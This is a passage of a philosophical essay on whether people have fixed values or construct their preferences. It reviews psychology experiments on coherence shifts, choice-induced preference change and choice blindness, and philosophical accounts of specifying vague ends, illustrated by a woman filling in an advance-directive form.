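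These results also make matching answers weaker evidence of a settled value, because the woman's answers about pneumonia, kidney infections and heart failure may all follow from how she happened to answer the first question.

People in the experiments may still have had a settled attitude to the noise. In one experiment, students ranked it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or running out of toothpaste at night. The arbitrary price had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have known roughly how unpleasant the noise was, but not how many cents would make up for it. Their trade-off between quiet and money was unsettled, like the woman's between life and dignity. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, goes further and questions whether people always know if a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.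 If they don't, economists cannot assume that voluntary trades make people better off.

### How deciding makes considerations cohere

In standard decision theory, a person's evaluations of the options' features determine her choice. Some psychologists think that her emerging choice also changes her evaluations. Suppose a graduate is choosing between a job with a higher salary and a job with a shorter commute, and she leans slightly towards the first. Her leaning makes that job's longer commute seem less of a burden, which strengthens the leaning. The stronger leaning then makes the private office at the other firm seem less attractive, and so on, until nearly everything seems to favour one job and she can choose with confidence. Psychologists call this process *constraint satisfaction*, because the mind adjusts many linked judgements until they fit together, and they call the resulting changes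 *coherence shifts*.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for such shifts in two experiments, each with 80 students. Before hearing about any job, the students rated how desirable various features were and how important salary, vacation, commute and office were to them. They then considered offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little vacation and a salary $600 below the industry average. Bonnie's Best offered more vacation and a salary $800 above the average, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

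In the first experiment, the researchers also put one firm in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the good location, 92 per cent of the students chose it, and when it had the bad one, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. The location also affected how they saw the rest of the offer. After deciding, students rated the features of their chosen job more favourably than before and the other job's less favourably. Those who chose Splendor now gave more importance to the office and the commute than those who chose Bonnie's Best, although the two groups had not reliably differed on this at the start. Having good restaurants nearby is a reason to take a job but doesn't justify caring more about a private office.

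The students might have changed their ratings after choosing, to justify their choice. The second experiment tested this by delaying the decision. The jobs did not differ in location, and the students learned that they should wait before choosing because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. While they waited, they rated the features again and then reported which job they were leaning towards. After learning that there would be no takeover, they made their choice and rated everything a third time. The table gives the average desirability ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers favour Splendor.

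| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Among those who chose Bonnie's Best, most of the change came before they committed to a choice. Those who chose Splendor moved in the expected direction, but the change in these ratings was too small to be statistically reliable. When the researchers combined desirability with importance, the Splendor group did show a reliable shift, but only after the final choice. Only one of the two groups in this experiment therefore supports the claim that coherence shifts come before the decision, although the researchers had found early shifts in other kinds of decision, such as judging legal cases.

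The shifts usually do not last. In a follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate the features again a week after choosing. On the original scale from −5 to 5, the students' ratings favoured their eventual choice by 0.41 before they saw the offers, 0.95 when they decided, and 0.10 a week later. The last figure was not reliably different from the first. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices, and in three of the four groups the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, which the researchers could not clearly explain.

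On average, the students already slightly favoured the job they went on to choose, and deciding widened that difference rather than reversing it. The researchers think a temporary shift is useful because it lets people make a difficult choice with confidence and approach the next one with their earlier preferences intact. It may also explain some regret, because once the shift has faded, the chosen option looks only slightly better than the other. But the jobs were imaginary, and the researchers expect that shifts may last longer when a person keeps going back over a decision or faces something unfamiliar.

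This evidence counts against the claim that a person's evaluations stay fixed while she decides, but she may still have fairly stable evaluations that she returns to afterward. If the woman finds, as she fills in the form, that dignity is coming to matter more to her and life less, her doctor could ask her to look at her answer again a week later to see whether the change has lasted.

### Whether choosing changes preferences

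A related claim is that people come to like something more because they chose it. The psychologist Jack Brehm first demonstrated this in 1956, and it was widely accepted for decades (Sharot and colleagues, 2010). In Brehm's free-choice design, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank all the items again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down, which psychologists call the *spreading of alternatives*. Lee and Holyoak (2023) write that psychologists have commonly explained this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down a painting she liked can ease that discomfort by deciding that she never liked it much.

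Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's liking for two art prints is fixed at 6.2 and 5.8, but she can only give whole numbers. She rates the first print 6 four times out of five and 7 otherwise, and the second 6 four times out of five and 5 otherwise, so her average ratings match her liking. There is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that she gives both prints a 6 in the first round, and the experimenter then asks her to choose between them.

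If she takes the print she really prefers, her second ratings will average 6.2 for the chosen print and 5.8 for the rejected one. The gap grows from 0 to 0.4 even though she likes both prints exactly as much as before, because her choice reflects a difference that her first ratings didn't show. If she picks the print she prefers only three times out of four, the average gap in favour of the chosen print is still 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. It disappears only if her choices are random.

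A control group that rates the items twice without choosing does not necessarily solve the problem. Researchers who used one often excluded the people in the choice group who picked the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter on average. They could not exclude the same kind of people from the control group, because no one in it had made a choice. The choice group therefore had a larger share of people who really preferred the higher-ranked item.

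The same mistake can occur when researchers look at a second choice instead of a second rating. In a 2007 experiment, Louisa Egan and colleagues found three items that a four-year-old seemed to like equally, and let the child choose between two of them. The child then chose between the rejected item and the third one. Only 37 per cent of the children took the item they had rejected, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not made the first choice. Slight preferences that the children already had could produce this result, even if rejecting an item didn't make them like it less. If a child chose item A over item B, there are three possible orders of preference for A, B and the third item, C: ABC, ACB and CAB. B comes before C in only one of them, so we should expect about a third of the children to choose the rejected item, which is close to the 37 per cent who did.

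Chen and Risen addressed this problem by having everyone choose but varying when they did. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first placed seventh and ninth. One group chose before the second ranking, and the other chose after it. In the group that chose later, the print they would choose had already moved up relative to the other by the second ranking, so choosing cannot be the only cause of spreading. Only additional spreading in the first group could be an effect of choosing, and Chen and Risen found little or no evidence of any in their experiments.

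Their objection included a general mathematical proof. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, shows that the proof is incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds. The example of the two prints does not depend on the proof and is enough to show that Brehm's design can mislead. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading also occurs in experiments with blind choices, where people choose without knowing which item is which. Such a choice cannot reveal an existing preference, so any spreading must have another cause.

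Researchers have since run many experiments that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that the result was due to journals publishing only successful experiments. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If two groups' scores follow a normal distribution and differ by *d* = 0.40, the average member of the higher group scores above about 66 per cent of the lower group. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences moderately, though Chen and Risen were right that the older experiments could not establish this.

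The effect may not occur in every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, by Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), reports no support for it in a large, preregistered experiment on decisions under risk with real incentives. A person may have less room to see new merits in a lottery she picked than in a painting, whose appeal depends on what she notices in it.

Chen and Risen's objection applies less to the experiments with job offers. Simon and his colleagues gave everyone the same two jobs, instead of picking pairs that each student had rated equally, so the choice could not reveal a difference hidden by equal ratings. A hidden difference also would not explain why the shift faded, since the second ratings of the two art prints would average 6.2 and 5.8 no matter how late students gave them. A passing mood might explain some of the shift, because a student who hated commuting that afternoon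 would choose the nearer job and also rate commuting as worse. But it would not explain why moving a firm to a better part of town changed the ratings of its other features.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers can also separate the effect of a choice from the preference behind it by deceiving people about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues (2013) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some rounds, they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps and accepted the rest, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. In experiments of this kind, people also readily give reasons for choices they never made.

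When the participants saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and at the end of the experiment they rated these faces as more attractive. The original choice could not have revealed a hidden preference for these faces, because the participants had chosen the other ones. Apparently, believing that they had chosen a face was enough to make them like it more.

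All these measurements came from a single session, but the effect can last longer. In a similar experiment reported in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers to a questionnaire about their political opinions. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the altered answers, and the shift was larger among participants who had argued for those answers. By contrast, most of the coherence shifts over job offers had disappeared within 15 minutes. Perhaps people remember their opinions, and the arguments they gave for them, longer than they remember how a cubicle seemed to them while choosing a job.

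Choice blindness casts doubt on the reasons people give for their choices. If the woman fluently explains why she ticked "comfort care", her doctor cannot infer that those reasons led her to tick it, or even that she remembers her answer correctly. If her form were copied wrongly, she might not notice, and might come to want the option marked on the copy. But choice blindness does not show that people have no preferences, since participants detected many of the exchanges. Someone who missed a swap between two similar faces may also have liked them almost equally and had little at stake.

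### Discovered and inherent preferences

Some defenders of stable preferences accept that first answers are unreliable but think that experience corrects them. Plott, who had tried with Grether to eliminate preference reversals and failed, proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences. He argued that people act on impulse and make mistakes when a task is unfamiliar, but that with practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect stable, consistent preferences. On this view, most psychological experiments test people before they reach that stage.

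Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences become stable. Their example is an expectant father shopping for a pushchair. He can see that some models are heavy and others light, but he doesn't know whether to want a heavy one for stability or a light one for easy steering. A mother who has already owned a heavy one knows that she wants a light one and how much this matters to her. In one experiment, 84 students earned points for listening to unpleasant noises of different loudness and length. Some only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others made easy choices, in which one noise was clearly the better deal, or hard ones, in which they had to trade loudness and length against points. Preferences became stable fastest in the group that made hard choices. In further experiments, making a choice and repeating choices both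 made preferences more stable.

Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences in a new domain and settle into stable ones with experience. Their result also fits Plott's view that people discover preferences they already have, because students who practised trade-offs might have been discovering how much they minded the noise. If Plott is right, an arbitrary starting point should matter less as people learn more, whereas people who are constructing preferences may become equally consistent around different values. The experiments with arbitrary prices favour construction, since groups that started from different prices did not draw closer over nine rounds, whether people named their prices alone or bid in a market. But nine rounds are not many, and nobody lost money merely for being inconsistent, unlike traders in the markets that eliminated preference reversals.

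In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended stable preferences in a different way. He argued that people have *inherent preferences*, which are dispositions to like or dislike things they may never have encountered. Someone who has never tasted a mango may be disposed to love it. She has no preference to report, and the way we ask her to rank mangoes against pears may affect her answer, but it does not determine whether she will enjoy the mango. Simonson thought researchers had overstated the case for construction because they mostly studied small trade-offs in artificial settings, where such dispositions have little influence.

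It seems very likely that people have such dispositions, but they would not be enough to support the fixed-values model. A disposition to enjoy something is different from a value that a person uses to assess her options. The woman may be disposed to live contentedly with severe dementia while a nurse washes and feeds her. That would not mean she already values such a life, and learning this about herself might make her want it even less. Even if the disposition does matter to her, she cannot check it by experience before she fills in the form, as she could find out whether she likes mango by tasting one.

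Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* suggests that people form preferences by retrieving past experiences and reactions, rather than by starting from nothing each time or consulting a fixed ranking. What they retrieve depends on what they ask themselves first. A woman selling her house thinks of its good features before its faults, and a buyer may do the reverse. Because recalling one set of facts temporarily makes competing ones harder to recall, the seller may value the house more highly than the buyer, even if they know the same things about it. Weber and Johnson add that answering a question can change what a person remembers later, so measuring a preference may alter it. Their model resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, but it also explains why the order in which ideas come to mind should matter. A person's memories can give her preferences some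 stability without containing a ranking of every option.

### Construction as a response to information

Psychologists have usually treated framing effects and preference reversals as failures of rationality. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) separate two claims that others have conflated: that people construct their preferences, and that they do so badly. A person can be rational without having assigned a value to every possible object in advance, and can construct a preference sensibly by using relevant information in the question itself.

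Doctors can describe the same treatment as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. Patients like it better under the first description, which violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should produce the same preferences. But a speaker's choice of description can convey information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and more likely to mention a new treatment's survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. A patient who hears about survival can therefore reasonably infer that the treatment is better than the alternatives. Listeners do draw such inferences, and when researchers prevented them, the framing effect became weaker.

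Defaults work in a similar way. Far more people are organ donors in countries where they have to opt out than in countries where they have to opt in. Inertia may explain part of this, but people also take the default as advice. In one study, participants who learned that policymakers had made donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of it. This inference was sound, since when other participants had to choose a default themselves, those who were willing to donate were much more likely to make donation the default.

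The options on offer can be informative too. In one experiment, people set salaries for applicants to a programming job. One applicant had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an obscure language, and the other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. People who saw only one applicant offered more when it was the one with better grades, while people who saw both offered more to the one with more experience. Someone who knows nothing about the language cannot tell whether 10 programs is a lot until she sees that another applicant has written 70, so the apparent preference reversal may reflect new information.

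McKenzie and colleagues think that when the context carries information, checking whether the answer stays the same is not a good test of rationality. They propose testing instead whether the context changes people's beliefs, and whether those beliefs alone would change their preferences in the same way. In the case of the programmers, researchers asked people who had seen one or both applicants how much experience was typical. They then gave these estimates to new participants, each of whom evaluated a single applicant. The salaries the new participants set showed the same reversal, although none of them had compared the two applicants, so what people had inferred about typical experience was enough to produce it.

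If this is right, some of the evidence that people construct preferences does not count against fixed values. Independence of elicitation requires a person to give the same answers only when the method of asking gives her no new information. A patient with a complete and stable ranking of outcomes should still respond to a hint about which treatment works better, as she would to any other medical fact. McKenzie and colleagues think that people construct preferences, but their argument makes this harder to infer from framing effects.

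The argument does not cover every case. A student learns nothing about a keyboard from his social security number, and the gamblers in Las Vegas knew all the odds and prizes before they chose or named a price. In those cases, no reasonable change of belief explains why the answers differed. The woman's form may influence her in both ways. If comfort care is the default, she might sensibly take this as her doctors' recommendation and give it some weight. But if a clerk chose the default because it came first in the alphabet, she would be mistaking it for advice, and her doctor could prevent this by telling her how it was chosen.

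## Making a vague aim more definite

The woman's doctor can tell her that a clerk picked the default on her form, but she still has to decide what to write. Suppose she knows that she wants to die with dignity but not what that involves. She cannot yet ask her doctor how to arrange it. Some philosophers hold that she can reason about the aim itself by making it more definite, which they call *specification*. If they are right, she may have good reasons for a preference she arrives at while filling in the form, unlike the students whose social security numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard.

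In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) gives an example from engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel straight there, with no stops or changes. Someone stuck in rush-hour traffic might say at once that we should build it. But no supplier could bid on a part from that description, so the engineers first had to finish deciding what they wanted to build.

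In Guinebert's interview *Praktische Rationalität und Arbeitsteilung*, Millgram says that people throughout society seem to think working out what to do means working out how to reach a given goal. Aramis does not fit this view, because the goal was not yet definite enough to reach.

### Means to an end and parts of an end

Aristotle seems to have shared the common view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to convince. But *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) explains that the Greek phrase translated as "means" literally refers to things "toward" the end. Many modern readers think the phrase also covers deciding what the end consists in.

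Aurel Kolnai put the opposite view in the title of a paper from the early 1960s, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He discussed how people take up ordinary ends, such as saving money, visiting a friend or buying a dress, in light of broader "themes" or "interests". David Wiggins developed the idea in the 1970s in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, which distinguishes two ways something can be "toward" an end. It can help cause the end, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. In these cases the person already knows what would count as success and needs a way to bring it about. Something can also count in itself as achieving the end, wholly or in part.

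For example, a couple might want to celebrate their anniversary. Hiring a hall is a means, so they can switch to a cheaper one without changing what they want. Dancing with their friends is part of the celebration. If they replace the dancing with a quiet dinner for two, they have decided on a different celebration rather than found another way to hold the same one.

Wiggins thought that outside technical matters, people usually begin with an "extremely vague description" of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. The difficulty is finding a description that they could act on and that would satisfy them. He wrote that "there is no room for means" until they have one.

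### Whether Aristotle allowed it

Wiggins and others read Aristotle as agreeing with them, partly because they worried about the alternative, on which he thought we can reason only about means. On that reading, nobody can have reasons for her final ends, and Aristotle's view seems close to that of Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

Cammack takes Aristotle literally when he says, several times, that we do not deliberate about ends. If "things toward the end" included what the end is, she argues, it would be unclear what he was denying. She also finds that he uses the verb "deliberate" only for practical matters in which a person has the power to act in more than one way. For his own inquiry into happiness he uses verbs that mean "consider", "examine" or "define". On her reading, nature sets flourishing as the final end of a human life, and nobody can choose a different one.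 People can still reason about what flourishing is, but this reasoning is not deliberation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* takes a position between the two. It holds that for Aristotle we presuppose that we have a final end, but practical reason helps us work out what it is.

The dispute so far is largely about how much the word "deliberation" covers, but Cammack also objects to specification itself. She thinks a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are simply three means to an amusing evening. In her view, words have their meanings for a whole community, so a person cannot have their own definition of "an amusing evening". Someone who does not fancy the pub can decide against it without defining anything.

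This seems right about the pub. A night there can turn out dull, so someone who plans one is choosing a means that may fail. It is less convincing about the woman's form. The public meaning of "dying with dignity" covers very different deaths, and she may want only some of them. Until she decides which, nobody can say whether antibiotics would help or hinder her, so her decision is not a choice of means. She isn't proposing a new definition of the phrase either.

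Cammack does allow communities to settle the question of whether a doctor's purpose is to prolong life whenever possible, to spare pain, or to explain the options and let the patient decide. On her view, law and custom answer this, not individual doctors. But a community that uses advance directives has chosen the last answer, at least in part, and so leaves patients to choose between prolonging life and sparing pain.

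### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson has given the most careful account of the relation between a vague aim and a more definite one. He defined it for moral norms in a 1990 article and treats it as a relation between ends as well in *Specifying ends* (1994), a chapter of his book on practical reasoning. One end or norm specifies another if it meets four conditions:

1. The two are of the same type. An end can specify an end, and a requirement can specify a requirement, but a permission cannot specify a requirement.
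2. Anything that satisfied the new one would also satisfy the original, if we read both as having no exceptions. Learning the cello specifies learning an instrument, because everyone who learns the cello learns an instrument.
3. The new one adds content about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Cutting "keep all my promises" down to "keep some of my promises" adds nothing of this kind.
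4. What it adds is relevant to the original. "Learn the cello from a teacher whose name begins with M" would normally fail.

The second condition mentions exceptions because most of the aims and norms people start from hold only for the most part. Someone who thinks she should help people in need does not mean that she should do so on every occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, medieval Catholic casuists, who reasoned about morality case by case, used a list similar to the questions in the third condition to collect all the features of an action before asking which of them mattered.

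Richardson presents specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to finding means to an end. In the cello example, we can't deduce from her wish to learn an instrument that she should learn the cello, since the violin would do as well. Buying a cello is a means to learning the cello but not a way of having learned it, so it fails the second condition.

### Two ways to die with dignity

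Suppose the woman's father refused antibiotics near the end of a long illness and died at home a few days later. Her mother, whom she nursed through dementia, recovered from several infections and also died at home, years afterwards. The woman thinks that both of them died with dignity. She could specify her own aim in either of these ways:

- To die with dignity at home in the care of her family, with her doctors withholding antibiotics once she no longer recognises her children.
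- To die with dignity at home in the care of her family, with her doctors curing every infection they can.

Both versions are ends, like the original. If she would call any death that fitted either description dignified, as she does her parents' deaths, then both meet the second condition. Both specify where she is to die, who is to look after her and how her doctors are to treat her. Their clauses about antibiotics are also relevant to dignity, for different reasons. The first connects dignity with her own state, because she does not want to live on for years after losing so much of herself. The second connects it with how other people treat her, because she thinks that doctors who leave a curable infection alone are treating her life as worth less than someone else's.

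The two specifications are incompatible. If she catches pneumonia after she has stopped recognising her children, her doctors would withhold antibiotics under one and give them under the other. Richardson's definition determines what counts as a specification of her aim, but not which specification she should adopt.

The definition also gives no clear answer where her idea of dignity is vague. If she writes that a familiar nurse may wash her, it is unclear whether every death that fits this description would be dignified in her original sense, so we can't tell whether she has specified her aim or changed it. It works better for an aim that is general but not vague, like learning an instrument.

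### Coherence as a test

In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying her ends arbitrarily. He answers that she should look for the specification that fits best with all her other ends. She has to notice which of those ends the situation affects, and he thinks this takes trained perception as well as reasoning.

She can do this without a master principle. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that we can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appeal to a third that is more general and more certain than either. According to Garver's review of Richardson's book, Richardson replies that more general considerations do not always have more authority, since some of our firmest judgements are about particular things. The woman may be surer that her mother's life was worth living than she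 is of any general principle about when life is worth prolonging. She can revise a principle to fit that judgement, or revise a judgement to fit a principle, and in the encyclopedia's words "prune and adjust" until her aims support one another.

Often this is enough. Suppose curing every infection would mean repeated hospital stays, and she has long wanted to avoid hospitals. She could write that her doctors should give her antibiotics as tablets at home but not admit her. This version serves her concern for continued life, her dislike of hospitals and her wish to be with her family. She reaches it by changing what life and dignity each require, so that they conflict less, rather than by weighing one against the other.

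The test works less well on the two original specifications. Richardson does not offer a formula for coherence, and Garver quotes his remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized" as having its own logic. But in 1998 Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a simple way to calculate coherence that makes the difficulty easy to see. A person divides her possible aims into those she accepts and those she rejects. She scores points for accepting both or rejecting both of two aims that support each other, and for accepting exactly one of two aims that conflict. The most coherent division is the one with the most points.

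Suppose the woman has two aims besides the two specifications. She wants to go on living, which supports curing infections. She also wants her daughter to be able to keep her job, which supports withholding antibiotics, since her daughter would then spend fewer years nursing her. We give the first supporting link 3 points, the second 2 points, and the conflict between the two specifications 5 points.

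| Aims she accepts | Points |
|---|---|
| Cure infections, go on living, daughter's job | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Withhold antibiotics, go on living, daughter's job | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Cure infections, go on living | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |
| Withhold antibiotics, daughter's job | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |

If she keeps both of her other aims, curing infections wins by 8 to 7, but only because we gave one link 3 points and the other 2. Those points represent how much each aim matters in this choice, which is part of what she has not settled. If she may give up an aim, as "prune" suggests, she can make either specification fit perfectly. In any problem of this form, swapping everything she accepts with everything she rejects leaves the score unchanged. So coherence alone never determines a single best arrangement, and she has to decide which aims she is least willing to give up.

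Richardson can reply that the person deliberating makes the final decision, not any standard of coherence, so she can reject a coherent arrangement that leaves out her concern for her own life. This is sensible, but it gives her less guidance than the test seemed to offer. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) quotes Richardson's objection to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of balancing principles by intuition. A critic could raise the same objection if the woman has to judge for herself which of two equally coherent arrangements to keep.

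Many writers in medical ethics specify general principles such as "do no harm" to fit particular cases. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that specifying always involves an appeal to what is good and bad for people, and so requires a theory of human well-being. Such a theory could favour one of the woman's specifications even if both were coherent. But it would address only which death was better for her, and she might also care about other things, such as her daughter's job.

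The woman also has reason to be cautious if she feels that one answer fits all her aims. She may have adjusted some of them without noticing, as the students did when they chose between two job offers.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Millgram once worked with Thagard on a coherence theory of decision, but in 2000 he published a paper on the drawbacks of such theories. One is the amount of calculation they require. There are 16 ways to sort four aims into accepted and rejected, but more than a billion ways to sort thirty. No known method is sure to find the best arrangement in a reasonable time for every problem of this kind. Shortcuts can find one that scores nearly as well, but it may accept and reject very different aims. For example, the arrangements in the first two rows of the table are one point apart, but following them would require opposite actions from her doctors.

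The results can also be unstable. If the daughter's promotion raised the value of the link with her job from 2 points to 4, withholding antibiotics would win by 9 to 8. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that minor changes in circumstances can radically change what is most coherent, and that a person who kept pursuing the most coherent option over time would be in danger. Such instability matters for a form that may have to last twenty years.

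Even if the woman could do the calculation and the answer never changed, checking her aims for coherence would only show how well they fit with one another. A man might have a coherent plan for a retirement of golf and peace and quiet, and be miserable within a month because he was wrong about what would be worth doing.

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram proposes instead that people learn from experience what is worth wanting. They draw general conclusions from particular judgements about what matters, as they do from particular observations in ordinary induction. The retired man might help at a school library one afternoon because a friend asks him to, and find to his surprise that he enjoys it. If this happens several times, he can conclude that teaching children to read is worth his while, although none of his earlier aims implied it. He might have to revise the conclusion after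 a bad term. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, treats pleasure as a way of finding out what is desirable for its own sake. It also discusses how love and friendship can help people adjust their ends, and a person can learn from a friend's experience as well as her own.

Experience could help the woman choose between her two specifications. She remembers how relieved she was each time her mother recovered, which is some evidence that such a life can be worth prolonging. But she felt that relief as a daughter, so it may be better evidence of what it was like to keep her mother than of what it was like for her mother to live with dementia. She could ask people in the early stages of the illness, who know more about it than she does. But her form would apply at a later stage, and nobody recovers from that stage to fill in a form knowing what it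 is like.

An experience can also create the liking it seems to reveal. The retired man may have enjoyed himself partly because he chose to go. His enjoyment is still some evidence, since a dull afternoon would probably have bored him anyway, but he should not assume that he had wanted to teach all along.

### Putting a value into words

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people partly shape their values by putting them into words. In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, he argues that we often begin with a confused sense that something matters, and that the words we find for it change our sense of what we want or think important. Describing a table, by contrast, leaves the table as it was. But people can't simply invent their values, on Taylor's view, because some descriptions are more faithful than others, and people can be wrong or deceive themselves about what matters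 to them.

The woman might at first describe dignity as not being a burden, and later as not being humiliated. She then remembers an aide who talked over her mother's head as if she were not there, and now understands why this made her so angry. She begins to care less about who washes her and more about whether they talk to her while they do it. Her concern has changed, but she did not invent the new priority, because she had been angry with the aide long before she could say why.

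Taylor argues against pure invention with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in occupied France cannot decide whether to stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. Sartre thought the student could only choose. Taylor replies that if choosing gave the two claims their force, the student could escape his dilemma by declaring one of them void. He is torn because both claims bind him before he chooses.

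In a passage that Garver quotes from Taylor's later book *Sources of the Self*, Taylor says that the good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, rather than contemplation being good because it belongs to the good life. Similarly, the woman's idea of dignity is made up partly of judgements like the one that carers should talk to her. She doesn't infer these judgements from a complete idea of dignity, and her idea becomes fuller as she makes them.

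It is hard to tell a wording that clarifies a value from one that distorts it. The people who argued for secretly altered answers to a political questionnaire also put a view into words and were shaped by those words, but the view had never been theirs. Taylor can call this a distortion, but it probably did not feel like one to them. One check is whether the new wording makes sense of reactions the person had before she thought of it. The woman's wording passes this test because it makes sense of her anger at the aide. If she said instead that dignity meant sparing the hospital expense, and nothing in her past suggested she had ever cared about this, she would have reason to suspect that the idea came from someone else.

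### The Humean objection

A follower of Hume may think this overstates the importance of specification, since reasoning can only show a person how to satisfy the desires she already has. Suppose a man who wants an amusing evening considers the pub, television and pool, and notices that only pool appeals to him. Presumably he would have enjoyed pool most even before he thought about it, so on this view he has discovered what his original desire was for rather than acquired a new end.

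Humeans can accept that people reason in this way. Bernard Williams, whose account of reasons for action was broadly Humean, expressly counted working out what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants entertainment, as practical reasoning. Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* discusses authors with a similar attitude, who call it "trivial" to test a set of commitments for coherence and clarity because this only makes explicit what was already there.

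The objection explains well the gaps that a person can fill in only one way. Whenever the woman imagined someone feeding her, she may have minded being fed by a stranger rather than being fed at all. If so, when she adds "in the care of her family" to her aim, she is spelling out something she wanted from the start.

It does not account for her choice about antibiotics. Both specifications satisfy her original desire to die with dignity, so if she comes to prefer one, the preference does not come from that desire. The Humean could say that her other desires determine the choice between them, as the wish to avoid hospitals determined where she should take her antibiotics. But they do not determine it if they conflict and she has no settled view of how much each one counts. The Humean also cannot appeal to her disposition to feel more content with one answer, because such a disposition, like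 an untested liking for mangoes, is not yet a desire.

His best reply is that she acquires a new desire without reasoning her way to it. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the original desire already contained the answer. It also ignores the mistakes she can make along the way. She might forget her daughter's job, or adopt a version that would allow deaths she considers undignified, and correct herself when she noticed. That looks like reasoning, even if it left more than one answer open and she had to commit herself to one of them. In another chapter of his book, *Practical reasoning*, Richardson admits that he shares no core concept of rationality with his opponents, so no single counterexample would force them to agree.

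Specification has limits that do not depend on Hume. Garver describes one of Richardson's examples, in which someone sets out to become a doctor, learns more about the work, and finds that law school looks better. That person has reasoned about ends but has not specified the first one, because becoming a lawyer is not a more definite way of becoming a doctor. Specification also does not remove every conflict. If the woman's ideas of life and dignity were so definite that she could not adjust either without betraying it, she would still have to decide which to sacrifice. She also has no aim she could make more definite to answer the form's question about whether a laboratory may keep samples of her blood.

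## Settling values by commitment and aspiration

Suppose the woman's two versions of dying with dignity, one with antibiotics and one without, fit her other aims equally well, but she still has to write one down. Philosophers disagree about what she would be doing. She might be picking one arbitrarily, giving herself a reason she did not have before, adopting a policy, or starting to learn about something she does not yet fully understand.

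### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting an option. A person *chooses* when she takes an option because she has more reason to take it than the others. She *picks* when she must take one of several options and is indifferent between them. A shopper facing a row of identical cans of beans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one. She takes one anyway, and doing so doesn't seem irrational.

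A graduate deciding between law and philosophy does not usually feel free to take either career in this way. In the example from *Hard Choices*, law offers financial security and philosophy offers intellectual excitement, so whichever she takes, she gives up something the other would have given her. The high stakes alone do not explain her hesitation, because she could easily pick between two identical pills even if her life depended on swallowing one. She is also not indifferent between the careers, since a slightly better office at the law firm would not settle the matter.

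Chang therefore matches each way two options can compare with a different response:

| How the options compare | Response |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Pick either |
| They are incomparable | Plump for either |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |

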